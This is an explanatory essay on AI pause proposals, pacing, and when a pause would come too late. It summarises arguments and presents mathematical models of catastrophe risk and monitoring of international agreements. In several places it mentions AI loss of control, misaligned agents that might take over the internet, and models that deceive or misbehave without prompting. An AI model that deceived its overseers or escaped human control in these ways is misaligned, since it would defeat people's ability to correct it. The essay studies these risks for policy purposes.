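# Whether it is too late to pause AI development if safety research stalls

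## What a pause would be, and what it means for one to come too late

A pause on AI development is a halt to the training or research that makes the most capable AI systems more capable, either for a set time or until a stated condition is met. People who propose a pause mostly want to give researchers time to learn how to make such systems safe before a developer builds one that nobody can control. Opponents doubt that developers would keep to a pause, or think the delay would do more harm than good. Much of the disagreement is about timing. AI companies are counting on safety research to keep up with the systems they build. If an important line of that research fails and nobody finds out until late, governments may have too little time left to respond.

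### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work to build their successors. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the systems in nearly the same words. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power behind it. This makes a pause harder to draft, because a law needs a specific cutoff, and a cutoff that fits one year's systems may miss the next year's.

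Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as people intend and to hold acceptable values, including in unfamiliar situations. It is difficult partly because developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and the tests they then run can't cover every situation. Some developers hope to speed up the work with automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research.

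Governments could restrict AI development by controlling compute, the computing power that developers need to train, run and experiment on AI models. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. Algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute by improving their methods, is much harder to monitor or forbid.

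Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the end point of that process, where a system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Nobody had reached that point when the essay appeared, but Anthropic's Claude models were already writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. RSI matters for a pause because it could shorten the time between one dangerous capability and the next.

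### The open letter of March 2023

The modern proposal dates from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, was one of the best-known early signatories (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023).

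The signatories called on all AI labs to begin an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and which should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, on tracking large pools of compute and on liability for harm. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. Six months seems to be a starting proposal, since the letter contains no estimate of how long the safety work would take.

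The labs did not pause, and some critics thought the proposal had already come too late. ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* quotes Greg Benson, a computer science professor, who called a pause "virtually impossible at this point" because individuals could now build and run their own language models. His objection doesn't apply well to the letter, since people running small models at home were not training a successor to GPT-4, but the underlying worry about enforcement has lasted.

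Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the opposite complaint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive or act as agents in any coherent way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he and Benson were both right, there was never a good time to pause.

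### Pausing, pacing and banning

A pause stops capability work but allows it to restart later. One known drawback is compute overhang. If factories keep producing chips while training is stopped, compute accumulates, and developers can make a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends.

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress without halting it. Jasmine Wang coined the term while working at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which she wrote with Korbak and Balesni after the company dismissed all three. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* then made the term common. Its signatories, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress, because those tools did not exist. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In Amodei's version of pacing, companies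 keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. One technique is a waiting period before developers may use a new model to improve later ones.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does not accept that slowing down is a milder form of pausing. He compares the situation to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. A driver who has no idea where the edge is has to stop, because braking from 90 km/h to 50 does not help. The analogy is fair if the fog stays as thick as it is, but Amodei's case for pacing rests on the fog thinning, because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. Whether slowing down is safe then depends on how quickly alignment research progresses.

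A conditional pause is a promise to halt if a stated event occurs. It is one kind of if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes as a company or regulator picking a "tripwire" capability and deciding beforehand what must happen once a model has it. Conditions can also be much looser and depend on a company's own belief rather than a measurement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

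A permanent ban would have no end date and no condition for lifting it. Some demands that sound like bans are long pauses. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. In practice, a pause and a ban can be hard to distinguish. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* suggests that demands for regulation could grow with AI's capabilities until an open-ended halt, which once sounded absurd, becomes a mainstream idea.

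Any of these can be unilateral or coordinated. A single developer can slow down by "burning a lead", in Carlsmith's phrase. A lead is the number of months by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival, so a developer with a four-month lead can spend about four months on safety before the rival catches up. A developer can also drop out of the race, but those who stay in it still pose the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is".

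The same reasoning applies to countries. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. He still wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, as a step toward a coordinated pause. A coordinated pause needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply. Without it, each side has to assume that the other may be cheating.

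### When research stalls

A research direction has stalled when it no longer advances fast enough to be ready when people need it. A method that needs four more years of work is on schedule if the systems it should make safe are six years away, but it has stalled if they are two years away, even if its researchers publish a good result every month. A direction can therefore stall because capabilities have sped up, even if the quality of its research hasn't declined. Researchers may also find it hard to recognise a stall in their own work, since a slow month and a dead end look much alike at first.

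Capability research can also stall, which has the opposite effect. Anthropic describes a future in which the trend flattens, perhaps because good research judgement does not come from scaling up data and compute, or because chips and electricity run short. The company thinks this is unlikely, but says it "would give governments and societies the most time to adapt" of the futures it considers. News that AI research has stalled can therefore be good or bad for the prospects of a pause, depending on whether capability or safety research has stalled.

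### The timing condition

Suppose that governments wait to see whether a research bet pays off before they change policy. If the bet fails, the change comes in time only if

**result date + policy lead time < closing date**

The result date is when it becomes clear whether the research direction has worked. Policy lead time runs from the decision to change policy until the new policy binds developers. The closing date is the time after which nobody could enforce a pause any longer, or a pause would no longer reduce the risk. It can arrive in any of four ways:

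- Enforcement fails, because algorithmic progress has made even the compute that escapes inspection enough to build dangerous systems.
- Rivals have caught up, so that a developer or country with no lead left would hand the frontier to others by stopping.
- AI research outruns decision-making, a mismatch that Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens to hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, a tree who takes a full day to say hello.
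- Political support has gone, because the governments that would have imposed or kept the pause have lost office or lost interest.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Developers begin a research bet today and will know in month 24 whether it has worked. A government needs 18 months to turn a decision into a binding rule, and the closing date is month 36. If the bet fails and ministers decide that same day, the rule takes effect in month 42, six months too late. To meet the closing date, they would have to decide by month 18, while the research is still under way and its supporters can still honestly say that it might succeed.

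One remedy is to learn the result sooner. If researchers agree at the start on intermediate tests that a research direction would probably fail if it isn't going to work, they might learn of the failure in month 15. Adding 18 months gives month 33, which is in time. Testing early also means more false alarms, since some directions that only needed longer will fail the tests.

Governments can also prepare the policy before the result is known. With a law already drafted, inspectors in place and a trigger agreed, the lead time might fall to 10 months, for a total of 24 + 10 = 34 months. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and supports it more confidently than he supports an actual pause. A witness before Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, similarly described an "off-switch" as the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop AI development, which is different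 from shutting it down. Preparing in this way commits nobody to a pause if the research succeeds, which probably explains why people who disagree about pausing can often agree on it.

The remaining remedy is to move the closing date back. If pacing delays it from month 36 to month 45, the original 42 months are enough. This works only if most of the leading developers slow down together. Automated alignment research, if that is the research bet, may also depend on more capable AI, and slower capability progress could then delay the result too. If the result slips to month 30, the rule arrives in month 48, and the pause is again too late.

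The remedies add up, so none has to be enough on its own. Learning the result three months sooner and cutting the lead time by four months gives 21 + 14 = 35, just inside the original closing date. The margin is far less clear in real cases, because each of the three terms is a range of guesses. If the closing date were equally likely to be month 36 or month 48, the unprepared government in the example would have an even chance of being in time.

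A pause that starts in time must also last until some other line of research succeeds. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could sustain a pause for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts that it could do so for decades. If the other research needed ten years, a pause that started in time but collapsed after four would still fail.

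## Arguments for pausing early and for waiting

If governments could keep up a pause for only a few years, they would have to choose when to start it. If they paused early, compute would still be fairly easy to track, but researchers would have only weak models to study. Waiting would give researchers more informative models, but a pause may no longer be possible by then. People who disagree about timing also disagree about whether a pause would be good and whether anyone could enforce one, and they tend to argue about all three questions at once.

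### Whether, how and when

Carlsmith's March 2026 essay helps separate these disagreements. The essay is about restraint in general, including pauses. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

To judge whether restraint is desirable, Carlsmith imagines an ideal version that binds every developer and that people start and stop for good reasons. Even this version would delay the benefits of safe AI. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a risk of roughly 0.75% per person. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people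 alive today and how much to humanity's survival. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose formal model counts only people alive today, supports a delay of a few years at most.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the feasibility of regulation within a country than of agreements between rivals. But he rejects the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, you do better to race too. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides racing and both sides waiting are stable outcomes,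 and which one results depends largely on what each side expects the other to do. The numbers are only an illustration, and a government that doesn't believe in the risk would race anyway.

Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause are worth the most, because researchers would do the easiest useful alignment work first. This supports even a short pause, but it doesn't settle when to start one. He notes that AI may make biological attacks easier, which favours starting early, because the world would be more dangerous during a later pause. But he also wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research during a pause, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Better models would probably do more of that work per month, which favours starting later.

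### Acting before the danger is clear

The most direct case against waiting comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, answer the question "Why not wait and pause later?" roughly as follows:

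1. Nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities.
2. A halt has to begin before developers train a dangerous system. Afterwards, governments would have to control how people run the system as well as how developers train new ones, and that takes more invasive measures.
3. Chips keep spreading and states may build secret facilities, so every year of waiting makes a halt harder to verify.
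4. Governments should therefore set conservative limits now.

They add that danger could arrive with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress in a single step. AI systems that automate much of AI research might produce more such steps, and better algorithms could then offset restrictions on hardware.

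The point about unknown thresholds applies at every date. Nobody could predict dangerous capabilities in 2019 either, and few people now think that governments should have stopped AI then. The case for urgency therefore has to rest on the claim that a halt is getting harder to verify. Verification gets harder as chips spread, but governments can also make it easier by building tools to track and inspect them. *Pacing the Frontier* said in July 2026 that these tools did not yet exist. The argument for stopping before a dangerous system exists is stronger, because a government can't count on recalling every copy of a leaked model.

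Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, also thinks the time to pause is now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and stresses that the figure is not precise. The estimate reflects his view that several of the most basic disputes about AI safety are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so waiting for them to be resolved is in practice a decision not to act. One can accept his premise about the big disputes and still hope to learn enough from smaller ones. Whether a particular alignment method works on next year's models is a narrower question than whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and researchers could answer it sooner.

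David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older form of Irving's worry in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. An early British commission thought its worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

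People sometimes cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to act early, but it supports acting early no more than it supports waiting. Acting early can mean targeting the wrong problem, as restricting cars because of the dust would have done. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. Advocates of an early pause therefore also have to assume that an unnecessary pause is easier to undo than a disaster that a pause would have prevented.

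### Whether a stop could be undone

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, defends that premise in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will still want it later, and she sees no reason to think they will decide less competently than people do today. She compares her opponents to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She admits that she may be missing something.

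A LessWrong user argued the opposite twenty days later. The case that wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes against a pause goes like this:

1. Only two basic forces push AI forward, the steady improvement of chips and the rapid growth of investment.
2. Investment depends on momentum and on the mood of the markets, so it would be hard to restart after a pause.
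3. A pause would therefore probably bring on an AI winter, a long period with little money and little progress.
4. Never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate existential risk.
5. Developers should therefore go ahead now, while they have the best chance they may ever get.

Investors are easily frightened, according to wolajacy, who cites the markets' reaction to the recent crisis around Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

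Even if this is right about investment, it doesn't show that superintelligence would never come. Chips would keep improving through the winter, as wolajacy accepts, so a later generation could reach the same point with much less money. That would be a long delay, and the losses from it would belong in a comparison like Carlsmith's. A pause also needn't be so hard on investors. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing AI systems, so companies could still earn money from them. A permanent stop would more plausibly come from politics, if governments kept a ban in place out of habit or for their own advantage. Grace's remark that people won't forget about a valuable technology is less reassuring there, because people could want AI back and still be unable to persuade every government to allow it.

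Delay would still harm people, especially those who are ill now. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends brain preservation to people who hope that superintelligence will save them. It adds that nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure. That is a fair question, but preservation does little to answer the objection that people will die waiting. As Carlsmith points out, even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve a person's risk of dying during the delay, and he thinks the real chance is well below 50%. It's better to admit that some people would die because of a pause and to ask whether it would save more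 lives overall.

### Waiting for better models

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 is that extra time is valuable only for what people learn in it, and researchers could learn little from the models of the time because they were too weak. He thinks time has since become far more valuable. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

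Amodei's account of 2023 has two problems. First, alignment researchers had plenty of work at the time. They were learning to train models on human feedback and had begun to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, including with a method from his own company. They did lack a model that could deceive them in earnest, and no amount of time would have given them one. Second, alignment research is only one use for a pause. The 2023 open letter also called for new regulators and ways to track large pools of compute. Officials could have started on both without better models, and that work would have shortened the policy lead time for any later pause.

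If researchers learn more from more capable models, as Amodei argues, next year's models should be even better to study, and someone could use the same argument in 2027 to say that a slowdown in 2026 would have come too soon. His case for slowing down now therefore also depends on the danger being close. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. So the best time to pause is when another year of better models would add more to the risk than to what researchers learn. People can agree on that principle and still disagree by years about the date.

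Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a broader case against pausing six months after the open letter. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, starts from the same concern about weak models, but she thinks a pause would do harm:

1. Alignment research depends on tight feedback loops, in which researchers test an idea on a real system, see what goes wrong and correct it.
2. A pause would break the loop by confining them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.
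3. Governments would probably pause only in some countries and leave hardware research alone. Development would move to less careful places, and AI could leap forward when the pause ended.
4. A sudden leap is where nearly all the catastrophic risk lies, because people would have little time to notice a problem and fix it.
5. A realistic pause would therefore make disaster more likely.

Her evidence that research stalls without good models to study comes from the years before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. She regards much of that work as a failure and notes that MIRI, then a leader in it, has said the same about its own efforts. She predicts that a pause would bring back those conditions. If she is right, a pause that governments impose because safety research has stalled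 could slow that research further.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI see the slow progress of alignment research as a sign that the problem is hard and may need a halt of decades, whereas Belrose thinks progress was slow because researchers had nothing realistic to test. Her explanation fits the years before 2020 fairly well, but it fits a pause that begins in 2026 much less well, because researchers would keep today's models, which can act as agents and sometimes behave badly without prompting. A pause would still stop researchers from checking whether their methods work on more capable models, which could matter a great deal for methods meant for superintelligence.

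David Manheim, a policy researcher who supports a moratorium, replied under Belrose's essay that she was attacking a straw man. He agreed that an immediate pause was infeasible. He wanted governments to start monitoring compute at once and work toward a lasting international regime, and he cited arms-control treaties and the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as proof that such regimes can succeed. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that a global agreement will follow, and that a partial pause might be all anyone gets. She opposes even an effective global pause, because she sees a 30–40% chance that enforcing it would lead to tyranny. Manheim's examples show that countries can jointly restrict a useful technology, but they are weaker evidence that governments could do so in the time available, since countries spent years negotiating those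 agreements and industry had substitutes for CFCs.

### The danger of a sudden jump

Compute overhang counts mainly against long pauses. Belrose estimated that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 2.5 years. If a pause stopped training but not chip development, the same sum would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Ending the pause gradually would soften the jump, but she doubts that governments would manage this, partly because they would face pressure to lift the pause quickly as rivals caught up.

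The same doubling rate gives a gain of about 1.7 times over two years and four times over five. This suggests that a short pause carries much less of this risk than a long one, though the real overhang could be considerably larger because these figures leave out the growing number of chips. A treaty that tracks new chips and limits how people use them would also leave a smaller overhang at the end of the pause than one that only forbids large training runs. Carlsmith wants safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, so that developers earn permission for one step at a time and the restrictions don't all end at once.

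The prediction of a compute overhang is also hard to reconcile with the fear of an AI winter. If a pause ended the investment boom, factories would sell fewer AI chips and less compute would accumulate. Both dangers could be present to some degree, but an opponent of pausing can't consistently predict both a complete collapse of investment and an enormous surge of compute soon after the pause ends.

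Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and later resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing, which would probably leave less unused compute to release, but concedes that no one yet knows how to implement it. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, addresses the risk of ending up in a worse position. If talks with China failed and its leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without falling behind. This limits the loss from a failed pause if American officials can tell in time that the talks have failed.

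### Too early in 2023, too late now

A pause is too early if researchers can't yet learn enough from existing models to make good use of it, and too late if it can no longer be enforced. Researchers' opportunities improve as models improve, but enforcement may get harder as chips and algorithms spread. If enforcement became impossible before models were worth studying, a pause in the intervening years would be both too early and too late, and there would have been no right year for one.

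None of the people discussed here argues for both. Amodei says that 2023 was too early, but he believes that slowing down now would be well worth it. Greg Benson complained that a pause had come too late, but he was writing around the time of the open letter and about small models. Among those who have examined enforcement more closely, Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, and Carlsmith guessed in March 2026 that compute controls could hold for at least a few years. Both warned that better algorithms could change this. Their opinions are informed, but they predate the acceleration that Amodei dates to about the summer of 2026, so they are evidence against "too late" but don't disprove it.

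The "too early" complaint applies to stopping the training of new models in 2023, but not to drafting laws, tracking chips or training inspectors. Manheim agreed that an immediate pause was infeasible but asked for this kind of preparation.

The distinction matters in the previous section's example, where the closing date was month 36 and a government needed 18 months to turn a decision into a binding rule. Suppose that models become worth studying only in month 30. A pause that starts between months 30 and 36 would be neither too early nor too late. But a government that waits until month 30 to decide would not have its rule until month 48, a year after the closing date. To have the rule ready in month 30, it would have to decide in month 12, when Amodei's argument would still count against a pause. If early preparation had cut its lead time to four months, it could wait until month 30 to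 decide and have the rule in force in month 34.

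## Mathematical models of when to pause

Whether a pause comes too early or too late depends on how dangerous AI is while everyone waits, how much researchers learn in the meantime and how quickly rivals catch up. Three papers from 2026 model these quantities mathematically, two by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and one by Nick Bostrom. Their conclusions about the best time to pause differ, and their assumptions are explicit enough for readers to see why.

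### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one developer during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and it uses 50% of that compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

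The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan expresses the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in operation, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the developer gains, however long that takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that shrinks both:

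**hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)**

During a pause the pace is zero, so step hazard stops and state hazard continues. Let w be the monthly hazard of standing still, A the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, and m the safety knowledge that researchers add per month of pause. If the developer afterwards resumes its old path at its old pace, a pause of δ months changes the cumulative hazard by

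**ΔH = −(mA − w) × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m**

A month of waiting is worthwhile if mA, the future danger it removes, exceeds w, the danger it adds. In the extreme case of stalled safety research, researchers learn nothing and m is zero. A pause of δ months then removes no future danger and raises the total by ΔH = δw.

At the start of the takeoff period, w is 0.00235 and A is 1.386. Gan sets m at 0.086, which means that a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause then lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This result is not evidence that a pause works, because Gan took both percentages from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose m so that the pause would produce the second one. The group's 40% was a judgement about a regime in which outside assessors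 estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, not about a pause.

The model is more informative about timing. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the takeoff period. By then, the current AI model is risky to keep running and new knowledge can reduce little of the remaining danger, so waiting another month stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. If the developer moves all its capability-research compute into safety during the pause, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast. This makes an early pause much more valuable but moves the cutoff only to month 16.7.

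These dates leave any government little time. If officials needed 18 months to turn a decision into a binding rule, as in the earlier example, a decision made on the first day of the takeoff period would take effect on the last day.

### A pause while compute keeps growing

The formula assumes that the developer resumes at its old pace, but it will resume faster if its compute keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples during a year-long pause, which doubles the speed of capability research because that speed grows with the square root of compute. A 12-month pause at the start therefore delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months, and the developer spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels.

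Suppose that researchers learn nothing during such a pause:

- Waiting adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard.
- The faster progress afterwards saves 0.201.
- The net change is −0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

The risk that a pause removes hardly depends on when it starts, but the risk added by waiting rises steeply as the paused model becomes more capable. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, so if safety research has stalled completely, a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe only if it starts before then. A pause that starts at month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 percentage points.

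The benefit of the early pause comes from compute overhang, which Belrose and others regard as one of the main dangers of pausing. Overhang is a benefit here because Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. Gan lists this assumption among the paper's limitations, and the result is sensitive to it. Step hazard accounts for half of the 1.386, or 0.693, so a 25% increase in it would cancel the saving of 0.173. After the pause, the developer would move through each level between 35% and 100% faster than it otherwise would, which could plausibly make each step at least 25% more dangerous. This result alone is therefore probably not enough to justify a pause in which nobody learns anything.

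Slowing down has no such compensation. If a rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the developer spends longer at every level. When safety research produces nothing, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 21-month waiting period raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows the last and most dangerous stretch the most. In this model, the extra months are therefore harmful if safety research fails, and supporters of pacing don't always say that they are betting on its success.

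### When safety research is less productive than hoped

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so Gan examines what regulators could still guarantee if they had to write rules without knowing this. In the scenario, regulators want to keep the hazard below 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. They also want no capability milestone to arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would overtake the companies by then.

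Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its compute into safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the permitted delay adds 12, which gives researchers 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value, no rule can keep both the hazard under the ceiling and the delay within 12 months.

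Gan also constructs a policy that does keep them. The developer puts all its compute into safety for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the original path needs only 12.5% of it, and the rest can go to safety. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. The policy also leaves customers with no service for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine any company or government accepting that. The paper doesn't establish whether some other policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

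A ceiling on monthly risk can make catastrophe more likely if safety research is less productive than expected. The developer has to slow down until its models are safe enough, which delays development by 25 months at half the fitted productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Gan finds that the ceiling then raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 and 20.1 percentage points respectively, because a lower monthly risk that lasts for years can add up to more than a higher one that ends soon. These increases assume that the risk at full speed stays at 75%. If less productive research also raises that risk, the ceiling at half productivity lowers the probability of catastrophe slightly, from 93.5% to 88.1%, but delays development by almost 33 months.

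Disappointing safety research undermines an open-ended slowdown that continues until models meet a risk threshold, but it only reduces the value of an early pause of fixed length, without making it harmful. If capability compute is moved into safety, a 12-month pause near the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points when safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted estimate.

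The same model can test Amodei's argument that time is worth more once researchers have better AI models to study. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, the best time to start a 12-month pause is still the first day, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. If productivity is constant but half of what researchers learn on the first AI models no longer applies to the last ones, the best start moves to month 2.1, but this is almost no better than pausing immediately. Waiting clearly helps only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge stops applying. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one. Three points is a small gain for waiting nine months if there is any real chance that a pause will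 no longer be possible by then. With a takeoff period of 36 months, the best start is month 26 and the gain is about six points.

### One country's pause and two countries' agreement

So far the rival has only been a deadline. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models it as a second country, six months behind the leader. This follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that knowledge developed by the leader reaches it. Diffusion fades as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn from the leader. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed s, the gap in capability were G and diffusion closed a share d of the gap each month, a follower facing a halted leader would catch up in

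**ln(1 + dG/s) / d months**

In Gan's scenario this process takes 12 months, twice the follower's lag. The 12-month estimate is another judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from it to find that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured that share directly.

The leader can therefore pause alone for at most 12.0 months without being overtaken. This table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe, assuming that safety research continues during every pause and that both sides comply.

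| What the two countries do | Length of pause (months) | Probability of global catastrophe (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both race | 0 | 80 |
| Leader pauses alone | 12 | 29 |
| Both pause | 12 | 27 |
| Both pause | 24 | 7 |
| Both pause | 36 | 2.3 |
| Both pause | 48 | 1.5 |

A one-year pause under an agreement is barely safer than a one-year pause by the leader alone. An agreement helps because it allows a longer pause. Most of the improvement comes in the second year, which fits Carlsmith's view that the first few years of a pause are the most valuable.

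All of these figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other country by making its AI safe or stopping it, perhaps through a defensive intervention. If the follower carries on after the leader has finished, the probability of catastrophe with a 24-month mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%. This assumption affects the results more than any choice of pause length in the table.

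An agreement must also hold when countries are tempted to cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. Without monitoring, these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks the prisoner's dilemma is a poor description of the AI race.

Monitoring can reduce the incentive to cheat. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts development and the cheater ends up in an ordinary race, with a payoff of 1.0. If the chance of discovery is at least 32%, a country gains nothing on average by cheating. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, that buys at most 0.056 findings per month, so inspectors would take 18 months on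 average to discover a secret programme. At this rate, they need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of discovering it.

They gradually lose that time because both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed to deter it (findings per month) | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
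|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Once the payoff in the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. In this example, that happens after month 18.9, and the agreement is no longer self-sustaining even though neither country has cheated.

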